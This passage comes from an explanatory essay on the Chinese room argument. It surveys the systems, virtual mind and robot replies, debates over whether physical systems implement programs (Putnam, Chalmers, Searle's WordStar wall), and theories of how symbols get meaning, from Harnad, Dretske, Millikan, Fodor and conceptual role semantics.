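An idea from a different debate gives this some support. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with a failing memory who relies on a notebook to store and look up information. They argued that the notebook can serve as his memory. If Otto can keep an ability by storing information outside his head, then Searle ought to gain whatever abilities the room had by memorizing the rulebook. But he still wouldn't know what the Chinese word for "hamburger" means.

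But the memorising argument depends on the doubtful principle that if part of a person understands something, the person does too. The philosopher Jack Copeland gave a counterexample. Parts of the brain solve tensor equations so that we can catch a cricket ball, but most people who can catch one could not solve the equations. Similarly, something inside Searle's head might understand Chinese although Searle does not. Inferring that no part of Searle understands Chinese because he does not is no more reliable than his first argument, which inferred that the whole system does not understand because one part of it does not.

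David Cole and Ned Block both compared the memoriser to someone with multiple personalities. Suppose a waiter asks him in Chinese what he would like, and he follows the rules to write a request for a hamburger without onions. He is surprised when it arrives. Searle would say this proves he didn't understand his own order. Cole and Block could answer that the order came from another personality.

Searle had anticipated something like this, and wrote that if the man contains two subsystems, they are nothing alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". That is a fair description of what the man knows about the Chinese symbols. But the dispute is about whether the Chinese subsystem knows more than that, so Searle can't assume that it doesn't.

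Searle's other objection was that the reply would imply that far too many things understand. The stomach processes information at some level of description, and he saw no principled way to say that the Chinese subsystem understands but the stomach doesn't. A supporter of strong AI can answer that the claim is only about systems that run the right program, and nobody has suggested that the stomach runs a program for speaking Chinese. Searle thought that one could describe food going in and out of the stomach as information just as well as one could describe Chinese writing that way. That raises the question of whether a physical system runs a particular program as a matter of fact or only because somebody describes it that way.

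### The virtual mind reply

It seems odd to say that a man, paper and baskets together have a mind, and some critics think the defenders of the systems reply made their position harder to defend by saying so. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, and Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher suggested an alternative when Searle's paper first appeared. On this *virtual mind reply*, running the program might create a new mind that understood Chinese and was distinct from both the man and the system running the program. Similarly, characters in a video game are distinct from the console. One console can run a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English at the same time, although the console itself can't be both clever and stupid.

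Cole developed the reply by asking what the conversation in the room would be like. Schank's programs could answer a few questions about what somebody did in a restaurant. A program that passed for a Chinese speaker would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?", "Where do you live?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Searle's own height, address and breakfast would have no influence on the answers, and neither would his beliefs or memories. So if someone in the room understood Chinese, it would be somebody else, with a character and history that came from the program and its data.

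In 1991 Cole added a case in which a single program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers display one set of memories, beliefs and desires, and the Korean answers display another. The respondent denies knowing Korean when asked in Chinese, and denies knowing Chinese when asked in Korean. If we take the answers at face value, there are two minds, because one knows Chinese and the other doesn't. They can't both be identical with the man, or with the whole system, since two different things can't both be identical with a third. Cole concluded that minds are more abstract than the physical systems that give rise to them.

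Cole's argument works only if the answers come from minds. A novelist can write letters from two characters who know different things and speak different languages, and nobody infers that the characters are two more people. A defender of Cole would say that the novelist's own understanding explains the letters, whereas the man in the room has no understanding of Chinese that could explain the answers. But the programmers do understand Chinese, and Searle could say that their understanding explains the answers as the novelist's explains the letters. Cole's example shows who would not be the one who understands, but it doesn't show that anyone understands.

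In "Computation and Consciousness" (1989), the philosopher Tim Maudlin drew the more limited conclusion that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities" (separate minds in the same physical system). Chalmers agreed and described the man in the room as a mere causal go-between whose own experiences are irrelevant to those of the whole system.

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, defended Searle against both replies. He took the question to be whether the program itself understands. In a 1992 debate with Patrick Hayes and Don Perlis, he rejected the appeal to virtual minds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he scornfully dismissed it as a heroic resort to metaphysics. Although nobody would have thought of a second mind in the memoriser's head if Searle's argument had not called for one, the idea that one physical system can support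 several distinct things is ordinary in computing, where a machine can run two independent programs at once.

The physicist Roger Penrose objected in 2002 that the reply is implausible. He imagined a room the size of India, with its inhabitants doing the processing, and found it very hard to believe in a "disembodied" understanding that had no effect on the consciousness of the people carrying out the steps. Penrose also has separate reasons, from mathematical logic, for denying that computation explains consciousness.

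Cole had already tried to weaken this intuition with a reverse thought experiment. He imagined that each of his own neurons was conscious and thought only in Chinese. The neurons would find it absurd that squirting chemicals at one another could produce somebody who understood English, yet Cole does understand English. If Penrose's sense of implausibility were a reliable guide, the neurons could use it to prove that Cole has no mind.

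Christian Kaernbach reported an experimental test of the virtual mind reply in 2005. His participants learned the arithmetic of a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). For example, the remainders that whole numbers leave when divided by 5 form a finite field, in which 3 + 4 is 2 because 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Kaernbach used letters instead of numbers and gave participants the rules as a table, which they eventually learned by heart. Those who had not been told what the letters meant mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of their meaning, as Searle would have predicted. Kaernbach also looked for evidence of a virtual mind in the pattern of their reaction times and found none.

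This does little to undermine Minsky's and Cole's view that a program able to hold a conversation might create a mind. Neither had any reason to expect a table for combining letters to create one.

### Which inference fails

Whether the replies succeed depends on what strong AI claims. If the claim is that whoever carries out the steps of C comes to understand Chinese, it is false, because the man carries them out and doesn't understand Chinese. Defenders of both replies accept this. If the claim is that *something* comes to understand Chinese whenever C runs, the man's ignorance refutes it only if we assume that he would understand Chinese if anything in the room did. Defenders of both replies reject this assumption. If either group is right, Searle is wrong to infer that nothing in the room understands Chinese just because the man doesn't.

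The three-premise version would also be weaker if something in the room might understand Chinese. The room would no longer be a clear example of syntax without semantics, so the third premise would lose its main support, though it could still be true.

But neither reply gives a reason to believe that there is any understanding in the room. The only evidence for it is that the answers are good, and the two sides disagree about whether good answers are enough. Searle made this complaint in 1980, when he accused defenders of the systems reply of begging the question, and he was right that they had no independent evidence of understanding.

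In 1990 Searle added that strong AI claims a computer with the right program *must* be thinking, not just that it *might* be. Maudlin's separate minds are only possible, which is enough to block Searle's refutation but far from enough to establish strong AI. Even if something in the room did understand Chinese, we still wouldn't know whether the program alone was responsible or what it was running on also mattered.

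In 2002, Herbert Simon, who helped formulate the physical symbol system hypothesis, and his colleague Eisenstadt accepted that Searle had refuted "logical" strong AI, the thesis that any program that passes the Turing test necessarily understands. They defended "empirical" strong AI, the thesis that a computer can be programmed to meet the ordinary criteria for understanding, and argued that three existing programs already met them. Searle would have replied that meeting the ordinary criteria is not the same as understanding.

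### Intuition and speed

Block complained in 1980 that the argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think". He thought science could overrule such intuitions and that we might have to adjust our concept of understanding to fit what we learn about machines. Daniel Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a story that draws out a conviction without proving it.

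The complaint that Searle relies on intuitions about machines is weaker against some parts of his argument than others, since he needs no such intuition to know that he doesn't understand Chinese. Larry Hauser objected that Searle may only seem to himself to understand nothing, because a person might understand without being aware of it. But introspection isn't the only evidence that Searle doesn't understand. If somebody showed him the Chinese word for "hamburger" and asked him in English what it meant, he couldn't say.

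There is no comparable evidence about the system, because nobody can take its place and report back. The memorising argument was meant to get round this by making the man and the system the same thing. If it fails, all that remains is the feeling that a man with a lot of paper could not have a second mind.

Several critics think that the feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese comes partly from how slow the room would be. If a computer needs a billion simple steps to produce an answer, a man who completes one step every second without a break will need nearly 32 years. Steven Pinker, a cognitive psychologist, made the point with an example from the Churchlands. Somebody waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and wrongly concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. A moving magnet does produce such waves, but visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions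 of times a second, and no arm can move that fast. Pinker thought that Searle had similarly slowed a mind's computations to a rate at which we no longer recognise them as understanding.

Searle rejected the comparison because electromagnetic waves have physical effects that explain how they make up light, whereas formal symbols have no physical powers of their own. The machine that runs the program has such powers, but according to strong AI they don't matter. This is a serious objection to the idea that symbols could turn out to be thoughts, as light turned out to be radiation. It doesn't answer Pinker's narrower point that the room's slowness may distort our judgement.

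Dennett went further and argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. A creature that can't work out what is happening around it in time to respond isn't intelligent in any practical sense, however complicated it is. On this view, a fast computer running the same program as the room could understand Chinese even if Searle is right that the room doesn't.

Maudlin disagreed, arguing that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thinking or consciousness. Besides, Searle's claim was about understanding, not speed of thought. If we met extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do, we would not conclude that we had never understood our own languages.

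Maudlin's answer seems right about understanding. It means that Dennett can no longer dismiss the room as too slow to stand in for a computer, and that Searle can't use its slowness as evidence that it doesn't understand. People who find it incredible that the room understands may be reacting to its slowness, which they could test by imagining that the answers came back at once.

### What philosophers think

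In a survey in October and November 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked professional philosophers whether the Chinese room understands. Of the roughly 1,030 who answered, about 67 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that it doesn't, 18 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that it does, and 15 per cent gave some other answer. They were not a random sample of the profession, since only 23 per cent of the 7,685 philosophers invited completed the survey, and many who answered this question had chosen to go beyond their 50 assigned questions.

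The wording in PhilPapers' *Survey questions*, "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?", also leaves unclear whether the question is about the man, the whole system or a mind that the program might create. Someone who accepts the virtual mind reply could therefore answer that the room doesn't understand. People could also give that answer and still think that machines can have minds. In the same survey, 39 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, and 27 per cent rejected it.

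## Whether a running program is more than syntax

Searle's three-premise argument starts from the claim that programs are purely formal. This is true of a program as a text, and a printed copy of SymPy's code would never add anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dennett similarly noted that a program lying on a shelf can't cause even simple addition, let alone a mental state. But strong AI is a claim about running programs, and a machine running SymPy is a physical object that draws current and gets warm.

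### Recipes and cakes

Chalmers wrote a parody of Searle's argument that depends on this difference:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So implementing a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

The conclusion is false, though each premise sounds true. A recipe isn't crumbly, but someone who follows it bakes flour and butter, and the baking makes the result crumbly. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) argues that Searle makes the same mistake of treating what is true of a program as true of its implementation. In a running computer, he writes, circuits and voltages causally affect one another much as neurons do.

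Searle could answer that a recipe names its ingredients, and that the flour helps make the cake crumbly. A program, by contrast, doesn't specify the material it runs on. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* he cites writers who were delighted that a computer could be made of cogs, water pipes or even pigeons trained to peck. If minds depend on their material as cakes do, the right program running in the wrong material would produce no mind. The parody can't settle whether minds depend on their material. It shows only that a process doesn't necessarily lack meaning just because the text describing it is syntactic.

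The word "formal" is also ambiguous. Kuczynski (2006), in *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, points out that "form" can mean either syntactic form or physical shape. A word in capitals and the same word in handwriting have the same syntax but different shapes. A program specifies syntactic form but not which voltages or beads serve as its symbols, while the machine that runs it responds only to physical differences. The man in the Chinese room recognises symbols by their shape, whereas in a computer voltages change and transistors switch without anything recognising a shape.

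Richard Yee's *Turing Machines and Semantic Symbol Processing* argues that a program is a description of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape and rewrites the symbols on it. A *universal* Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine as part of its input and reproduces that machine's results. A computer running a calculator program therefore carries out two computations at once, its own and the calculator's, while a calculator built only to add carries out one. The man in the room plays the part of the universal machine, so his ignorance of Chinese is no evidence about whether the machine described in the rulebook understands it. This makes the virtual mind reply more exact but no stronger, since Yee grants that it establishes only that the second computation might understand Chinese.

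### How rules can lead to truths

It may seem surprising that a machine that responds only to voltages so often gives true answers. Logic explains how it can, and a variant of the letter game is enough to show it. As before, each `a` is a tally, `b` means "plus" and `c` means "equals". This time the player starts with the row `bc` and may use two rules as often as she likes:

1. Add an `a` at each end of the row.
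2. Add an `a` just after the `b` and another at the right-hand end.

If she uses rule 1 twice, she gets `abca` and then `aabcaa`. She then uses rule 2 three times and gets `aabacaaa`, `aabaacaaaa` and `aabaaacaaaaa`. The last string stands for 2 + 3 = 5.

She can never produce a false sum. The starting row, 0 + 0 = 0, is true. Rule 1 turns *x* + *y* = *z* into (*x* + 1) + *y* = *z* + 1, and rule 2 turns it into *x* + (*y* + 1) = *z* + 1. Under either rule, the new row is true if the old one was, so every row she can reach is true. Logicians call a system *sound* if its starting points are true and its rules never lead from a true statement to a false one.

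Whether a system is sound depends on how its symbols are interpreted. If `b` means "minus", rule 2 turns the true equation 0 − 0 = 0 into the false equation 0 − 1 = 1. If the rows instead represent multiplication of powers of two, each rule doubles one factor and the product, so the system is sound again.

A player can follow rules that mention only letters without knowing that the letters stand for numbers, but the proof that the rules are sound is about numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that logicians must supply an interpretation separately and then prove that the rules preserve truth. Mathematica's rules were not sound in one case, where combining two sensible rules about infinity lost a minus sign.

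The philosopher John Haugeland summed up the idea in 1985 in a slogan that Chalmers quotes: if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. He had in mind a machine whose parts respond only to the form of its symbols, but whose output consistently makes sense when read as intended. This gave cognitive scientists hope of explaining why one thought sensibly follows another. If thoughts are something like sentences in the brain, and the brain transforms them by sound rules, true thoughts will lead to more true thoughts.

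Haugeland's slogan is right about how symbols can stay in agreement with an interpretation, but it doesn't explain how they come to have a meaning. The two rules of the letter game work equally well for addition and for multiplying powers of two, so they can't make the rows about one rather than the other. A more complicated system would have fewer sensible readings, perhaps only one. But being the only reading that fits wouldn't make it the symbols' meaning, just as matching the coast of exactly one island wouldn't make a random scribble a map of that island.

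### The wall that runs WordStar

In his Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that computers have syntax. In his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, he argued that they don't have even syntax in their own right.

Searle said that a carburettor can be made of brass or steel but is defined by its physical effect, which is why nobody suggests making one out of pigeons. By contrast, the standard definition of a computer requires only that we can assign 0s and 1s to its states. Block had described an electronic gate in which 4 volts and 7 volts stand for the two digits only by convention, and another gate that works with cats, mice and cheese. Searle concluded that people assign computation to physical things rather than discover it in them. He added that we might find objects in nature shaped like chairs, but they function as chairs only if somebody uses them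 or regards them as chairs.

If assigning symbols to something is enough to make it a computer, then everything is a computer. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. The brain would then be a digital computer only in the sense that everything is, including the stomach and the state of Kansas.

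In a letter to The New York Review of Books the same year, Searle added beer cans to the list. The biologist John Maynard Smith replied that something isn't a computer just because it can be described in computational terms. A computer can simulate digestion or the weather, but nobody can use a digestive tract to simulate the weather.

Searle accepted that the users of an ordinary computer interpret its states as symbols. The brain has no user, unless we imagine a little man inside it who reads the symbols, and then we would have to explain how he does it. Dennett replaced the little man with teams of ever stupider ones. Several who can only add replace the one who multiplies 6 by 8, and others who can only swap 0s and 1s, which a switch can do, replace them. Searle objected that somebody must still count the switch's positions as 0 and 1.

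### Which systems run a program

If the wall ran every program, strong AI would imply that the wall had every kind of mind a program could produce. The philosopher Hilary Putnam had reached a similar result in 1988, arguing in detail that an ordinary object such as a rock goes through the states of any automaton. Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that matching states to symbols is not enough to run a program.

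A *finite-state automaton* is an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a table that gives the next state and output for each combination of state and input. On Chalmers's definition, a physical system implements the automaton if we can match its states, inputs and outputs to the automaton's so that every line of the table holds. A line holds if being in the matching state and receiving the matching input would reliably cause the system to enter the right next state and produce the right output. Some combinations of state and input may never occur, so implementation depends on what the system *would* do as well as what it does.

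A *parity checker*, which keeps track of whether it has received an even or odd number of 1s, has a table of four lines:

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0 | Even |
| Even | 1 | Odd |
| Odd | 0 | Odd |
| Odd | 1 | Even |

A lamp with one button that turns it on and off can implement this table. "Off" matches Even and "on" matches Odd. A press during a given second counts as 1, and no press counts as 0. The table needs no column for outputs because the light shows the answer.

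Now compare a stone that is warming up in the sun. A light tap during a given second counts as 1, and no tap counts as 0. Suppose the lamp and the stone both receive the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1. Meanwhile the stone passes through five slightly different physical states, *p*₀ to *p*₄, and somebody gives these states labels that fit the table:

| | Start | After 1 | After 0 | After 1 | After 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
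| Lamp | off | on | on | off | on |
| Stone | *p*₀ | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ |
| Stone's label | Even | Odd | Odd | Even | Odd |

There were three 1s, so the stone's last label, Odd, is correct. But suppose the second input had been 1 instead of 0. The lamp was on, so the press would have turned it off, as the table requires. The stone was in state *p*₁, labeled Odd. A light tap doesn't stop the sun from warming it, so it would still have moved to *p*₂, which is also labeled Odd, but the table requires Even. The stone therefore doesn't implement the parity checker, even if nobody ever gives it that extra tap.

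Swapping the labels of *p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄ would fit the new inputs but not the old ones. Whoever writes the labels also has to work out the parity first, while someone who hasn't counted can read the answer from the lamp.

### Harder cases

The example needs inputs. An automaton without them just runs through a fixed series of states. Chalmers showed that any object containing a reliable clock and a "dial", a part that stays wherever it is set, implements every such automaton. He concluded that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind.

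Inputs don't remove the problem entirely. Suppose every tap left a scratch on the stone and every second without a tap left a different mark. Each history of inputs would then produce its own pattern of marks, and somebody could label every possible pattern Even or Odd in advance. This stone would satisfy all four lines. Chalmers accepted a general result of this kind and found it troubling. It implies that if you add a dial and a record of inputs to a device that always outputs 0, the device implements a program that laboriously tests whether numbers are prime and then outputs 0 regardless.

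Chalmers's remedy was to require more structure. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, each overall state has many components, as a computer's memory has many cells. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system, and the regions must affect one another as the automaton's transition table specifies. A thousand components with ten possible values each have 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations, and the system must respond correctly to every one. Chalmers calculated that an arbitrary set of physical states would have less than one chance in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to the power of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of doing so.

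Some contrived systems would still satisfy this definition, but each of their components would have to record the states of all the components at every step. A system with three components would triple in size at each step and soon outgrow the known universe. Chalmers thought even these systems should not count as running the program and that his definition needed a further condition, perhaps that a uniform mechanism produces each transition.

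Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argues that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same series of states as an automaton running a particular program on a particular input. The unscratched stone did this with 1, 0, 1, 1. Going through the same states isn't enough for calculation, since a calculator stuck on "4" doesn't add when somebody happens to enter 2 + 2.

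Consciousness is a harder case. Maudlin asked in 1989 whether blocking a connection that a system isn't using could change what it experiences. If someone jams the lamp's button during a second when nobody presses it, the lamp does exactly what it would have done anyway, but for that second it no longer implements the parity checker. It would be strange if a mind could disappear because someone blocked a part it wasn't using. Chalmers acknowledged that Maudlin's argument needed a full treatment, which he did not attempt in his reply to Putnam.

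### What Searle's critics replied

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises three replies to Searle from 2002. In one, Block objects that when Searle says a wall could count as running WordStar, he ignores what would have to be true of the wall in other circumstances. If the wall really ran WordStar, one could do something to it that amounted to pressing a different key, and its later states would change accordingly.

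Rey pointed out that Searle can't conclude that symbols depend on an observer just because physics doesn't define them. Physics doesn't define kidneys either, and animals had kidneys long before anyone observed them.

Haugeland argued that a symbol has to be something a system can write and later read back. A word processor stores a letter and retrieves it, but no system writes and reads back a chance pattern of molecules in a wall.

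Searle partly anticipated these replies in 1990, when he granted that a stricter definition of computation, which took account of the causal relations between a program's states, could probably exclude the wall. He thought this wouldn't help, because a physical state is computational only relative to a role somebody assigns it. But once the wall is excluded, there is much less reason to believe this. The lamp switches as the table describes whether or not anyone has written the table down. If Searle insisted that "computation" implies a user, as he thinks "chair" does, supporters of strong AI could give up the word and claim that the right causal organisation is enough for a mind.

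The stricter definition also helps with a puzzle Searle raised. People explain what a computer does by saying that it is running the text editor vi rather than another editor, emacs. Searle compared this to explaining a book's opening remark about happy families by saying that the book is *Anna Karenina*. On Chalmers's definition, the explanation is more informative, because saying that a machine is running vi specifies how it would respond to any keystroke.

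Chalmers agrees that a description can depend partly on our interests. The computer on his desk runs a text editor and a clock program at the same time. We can choose which to talk about, but whether the computer runs each program is a matter of fact.

### Meaning after implementation

The causal structure of a running program doesn't depend on an observer, but its interpretation still might. Suppose an electronic gate produces 7 volts when both its inputs are 7 volts, and 4 volts otherwise. If 7 volts means "true", the gate computes "and". If 4 volts means "true", it computes "or", because its output is then true whenever at least one input is. Nothing about the gate on its own determines which reading is right.

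Rey thinks a computer's symbols can have meaning even though the rules of the computation don't refer to what the symbols stand for. In his view, people's mental states get their meaning from their computational organisation and causal relations to the world.

Haugeland argues that a processor must in some sense understand the commands in its program, because it executes them as specified. This thin sense of "understand" connects a command with an operation inside the machine, much as Newell and Simon's definition of designation does, but it doesn't connect the word "hamburger" with hamburgers. For that connection, Haugeland appeals to a wider system that includes sensors and the representations they produce of outside objects.

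Chalmers calls his account of implementation the easy half of the story and leaves open how a running program comes to have content. He argues that if brains have meaning because of their causal organisation and causal relations, the same will be true of implementations. Searle would deny that these alone give brains meaning, since he thinks the specific biology of the brain matters too. Harnad (2012) also disagrees with Chalmers, arguing in *The causal topography of cognition* that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but can't implement it by computation.

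## What could make a machine's symbols be about something

Harnad's disagreement with Chalmers goes back to a question he had raised two decades earlier. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how the meanings of a machine's symbols could belong to the machine itself instead of depending on the people who read them. Even if it is a fact that a computer runs its program, as Chalmers argued, the word "hamburger" in its memory may have no more connection to hamburgers than the same word in a closed book.

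### A dictionary of nothing but words

Harnad's example was learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. The entry for "zebra" leads to the words for "horse" and "stripes", and their entries lead to more words. He thought an adult might just manage it, since scholars have deciphered ancient languages in much this way. But those scholars already had a language, knew a good deal about the world and could guess what an ancient people was likely to write about. A learner with no first language would have none of this help. Harnad compared a machine that only manipulates symbols to such a learner. He added a point directly relevant to language models, that access to everything ever written in Chinese would not improve the machine's chances.

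Harnad's story resembles Searle's Chinese room, but it applies to fewer kinds of program. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Searle's criticism covers both programs that manipulate symbols by rules and neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Harnad's criticism covers only the rule-based programs, and he believed his problem could be solved.

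Stevan Harnad's solution starts from the senses. A machine with a camera first needs copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensor. By laying one copy over another, it can tell whether two views differ and by how much. It can't yet recognise a horse, because the shapes of horses, mules and donkeys blend into one another. So a neural network has to find the features that separate horses from whatever the machine might confuse them with, and feedback corrects it when it gives the wrong name. Once the machine has learned "horse" and "stripes", it can define a zebra as a horse with stripes. The new word gets its connection to the world from the old ones, so the machine could recognise a zebra the first time it saw one.

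Harnad thought that the copies, like the image in a camera, had no meaning of their own. In his view the names become meaningful when the machine can combine them systematically into statements and also discriminate, identify and describe the things they refer to. Even then he saw no guarantee that the machine would have meaning in the subjective sense, and by 2012 he was arguing that a robot with grounded symbols could still lack the feeling of understanding.

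Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, argued that grounding is impossible if the mind is a digital computer and no meanings are inborn. On this argument, a computer that works on meaningful symbols must have had some meanings from the start, while one that works on meaningless symbols has no thoughts with which to attach meanings to anything. This is a serious difficulty for the view that a machine decides what its words will stand for. Harnad's network, however, learns through feedback, which changes its connections until it produces the name for horses and not for mules, without deciding anything. If that is a way of acquiring meaning, it doesn't require earlier meanings.

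### Cameras and limbs

Several of Searle's early critics had proposed something similar, which he called the *robot reply*. They accepted that a computer shut in a room doesn't know what a hamburger is. People know because they have seen, made or eaten one, or because someone has described it in terms of things they already knew. So they suggested putting the computer in a robot with cameras, microphones, wheels and arms, and letting it learn as a child does.

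Searle answered that a camera supplies only more symbols. Suppose a ticker tape in the Chinese room prints rows of 0s and 1s, and the rulebook tells the man how to use them along with the Chinese characters. The digits come from a camera pointed at a hamburger, but he doesn't know that, and they don't help him attach a meaning to any Chinese word.

In his 1980 commentary on Searle's paper, Fodor agreed that running the same program as a brain is not enough to have beliefs, but he thought a computer with the right causal connections to the world might have them. He argued that Searle had shown only that a man reading a tape is the wrong connection, and had inferred from this that no connection would work. Fodor admitted that nobody yet knew what the right connections were.

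Fodor has the stronger argument here. A man inside the robot couldn't learn what "hamburger" means from the digits on the tape, but people see hamburgers even though nobody inside their heads interprets the signals from the optic nerve. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) treats Searle's argument as a challenge to explain how a system can understand Chinese when the part that manipulates the symbols does not.

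Someone who accepts the robot reply can still claim that a digital computer could think, but has to give up strong AI. If the robot understands because of its dealings with hamburgers, then it doesn't understand just because it runs the right program. The philosopher Tim Crane, who ended up accepting a version of the reply, conceded this.

Harnad also complained that explaining how to connect symbols to the world "in the right way" is nearly the same problem as explaining cognition. Several philosophers have tried to say what the right way is. A good theory has to explain error, because a cow can prompt a thought about horses.

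### Information and learning

The philosopher Fred Dretske started from cases in which one thing carries information about another without anyone's interpreting it. A phone that is working properly rings only when someone has dialled its number, so the ringing carries the information that someone has. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gave this definition, in which *k* stands for what the receiver already knows:

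A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone.

A fuel gauge's reading carries the information that there is some fuel left if the gauge couldn't show that reading with an empty tank. The connection must also be lawful. A thermometer in one room carries no information about another room that happens to be equally warm, because its reading wouldn't change if the other room cooled down.

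Dretske had two reasons for requiring a probability of exactly 1. If a bag holds 94 red balls and 6 white ones, someone who draws a ball without looking doesn't know it is red, so it would be odd to say she has the information that it is. A lower threshold would also break chains of communication. If C makes B 91 per cent likely, and B makes A 91 per cent likely, C may make A only about 83 per cent likely. With a threshold of 90 per cent, the information would be lost even though each link met the threshold.

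Information in this sense can't be false. If the gauge sticks, its reading stops carrying information about the fuel. To explain how beliefs can be false, Dretske appealed to learning. While a child is learning about dogs, some state of her brain acquires the function of carrying the information that a dog is present. If a wolf later triggers that state, it fails to perform its function, and she falsely believes that she is looking at a dog, because the content of her belief is the information the state developed to carry. Egan's *How to think about mental content* quotes a later passage in which Dretske wrote that only a system that can get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right.

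Swampman is an imaginary being that lightning creates in a swamp and that happens to match a living person molecule for molecule. It would talk about hamburgers exactly as that person does, but Dretske denied that it would have any beliefs, because none of its states has acquired a function through natural selection or learning. Its states aren't meant to indicate anything, so they can't be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such states to counterfeit money, which may be perfect in every detail but comes from the wrong place.

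Dretske also agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add; people use them to add. In a 1985 passage quoted by the philosopher Ansgar Beckermann, Dretske allowed that machines, like dogs, can pick up information and respond to meaningful signs, but denied that the meaning of the signs helps explain what the machines or dogs do. A dog that sniffs out marijuana responds to an internal sign of it without believing that it is marijuana. An adding machine would operate the same way if its "7" stood for seventy.

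His objection concerns the machines' history, not their material. He told Dennett in correspondence that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality by learning, although it couldn't have any when it was first made. On this view, a robot that had learned to recognise horses would have a better claim to original intentionality than Swampman.

Fodor objected that the theory needs a sharp line between learning and using what one has learned, and he doubted that there is one. If a wolf would have triggered the child's state even during her lessons, then perhaps the state carried only the information that a dog *or a wolf* was present. She would then make no mistake when a wolf triggers it later. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, because a state can never be mistaken if its meaning is a disjunction ("dog or wolf or...") of everything that can trigger it.

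### What a state is for

Ruth Millikan bases her theory on a longer history. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. Millikan thinks that representations have functions in the same way. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things and will swallow a lead pellet tossed past it. Flies and pellets produce the same signal in its brain, but the signal helped the frog's ancestors only when there was something to eat. A frog that snaps at a pellet has therefore made a mistake, even if it can never tell the difference.

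The history of selection explains how a state can often be wrong and still be about something, but it is less useful for determining exactly what the state is about. The frog's signal could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". If most small dark moving things in the frog's environment were flies, natural selection would have favoured the same frogs whichever of the three the signal meant.

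Swampman has no history of selection, so under Millikan's theory it has no thoughts either. A machine can have functions, because engineers choose its parts for what they do, but those functions might seem to reflect only the engineers' purposes.

### Horses that cause "horse" and cows that do

Fodor wanted to explain error without mentioning purposes or evolution. Suppose someone sees a cow on a foggy evening and thinks "horse". The cow causes this thought only because she takes it for a horse, so if horses didn't cause that thought, cows wouldn't either. But horses would still cause it even if she learned never to mistake a cow for one. On his account, this *asymmetric dependence* is why the thought is about horses and why it is an error when a cow causes it.

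The theory requires only that certain things would happen in certain circumstances, so any system with the right dependencies could have thoughts. That includes a robot and, once it has the right dispositions, Swampman.

However, it is hard to show that the dependence runs only one way. Shrews sometimes cause the thought "mouse" because they look like mice. They might stop causing it because the person had learned to tell the two apart, in which case mice would still cause it. But they might also stop because looking like a mouse no longer had any effect on her, in which case mice would stop causing it too. Fodor needs a principled reason to ignore the second possibility. Dennett raised the related problem of showing that "horse" means horses and not "horses and anything that looks much like one".

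None of these theories has won general agreement. One commenter on Gualtiero Piccinini's philosophy blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* was inclined to think they had failed, because no natural relation seemed to give thoughts a definite content. But the commenter added that philosophical theories generally fail, so these might be no worse than others.

### Role among other symbols

Other theories explain meaning by what is inside the system. On a *conceptual role* theory, a state means "kiwi" because of its connections to states that mean "bird" and "flightless", and perhaps to pictures of typical kiwis. Those states get their meaning from further connections. William Rapaport, a computer scientist, calls his version "syntactic semantics". He thinks understanding is a kind of syntax that links words to concepts, which are also symbols in the same system.

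Such a theory can easily explain some errors. If the connections of "kiwi" make it mean a certain flightless bird, then someone who takes a pigeon for a kiwi is wrong, because a pigeon isn't that bird. But a person who thinks that kiwis can fly has connected "kiwi" with flying. If all her connections determine what she means, she is thinking of something else and isn't wrong about kiwis. Supporters of the theory therefore have to say which connections determine meaning, and they have not agreed on an answer.

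Of the theories of meaning, this theory offers the best hope for strong AI, because a program could supply all the connections by itself. It is also the most vulnerable to Harnad's dictionary example. A dictionary connects every word to other words, and someone who knows no Chinese could follow those connections through a Chinese dictionary forever without learning what any word means. The letter game raises another difficulty, since the same rules fit both addition and the multiplication of powers of two. In 1986 Block responded by combining the two approaches, so that a state's meaning depends partly on its role in thinking and partly on its causal relations to the world.

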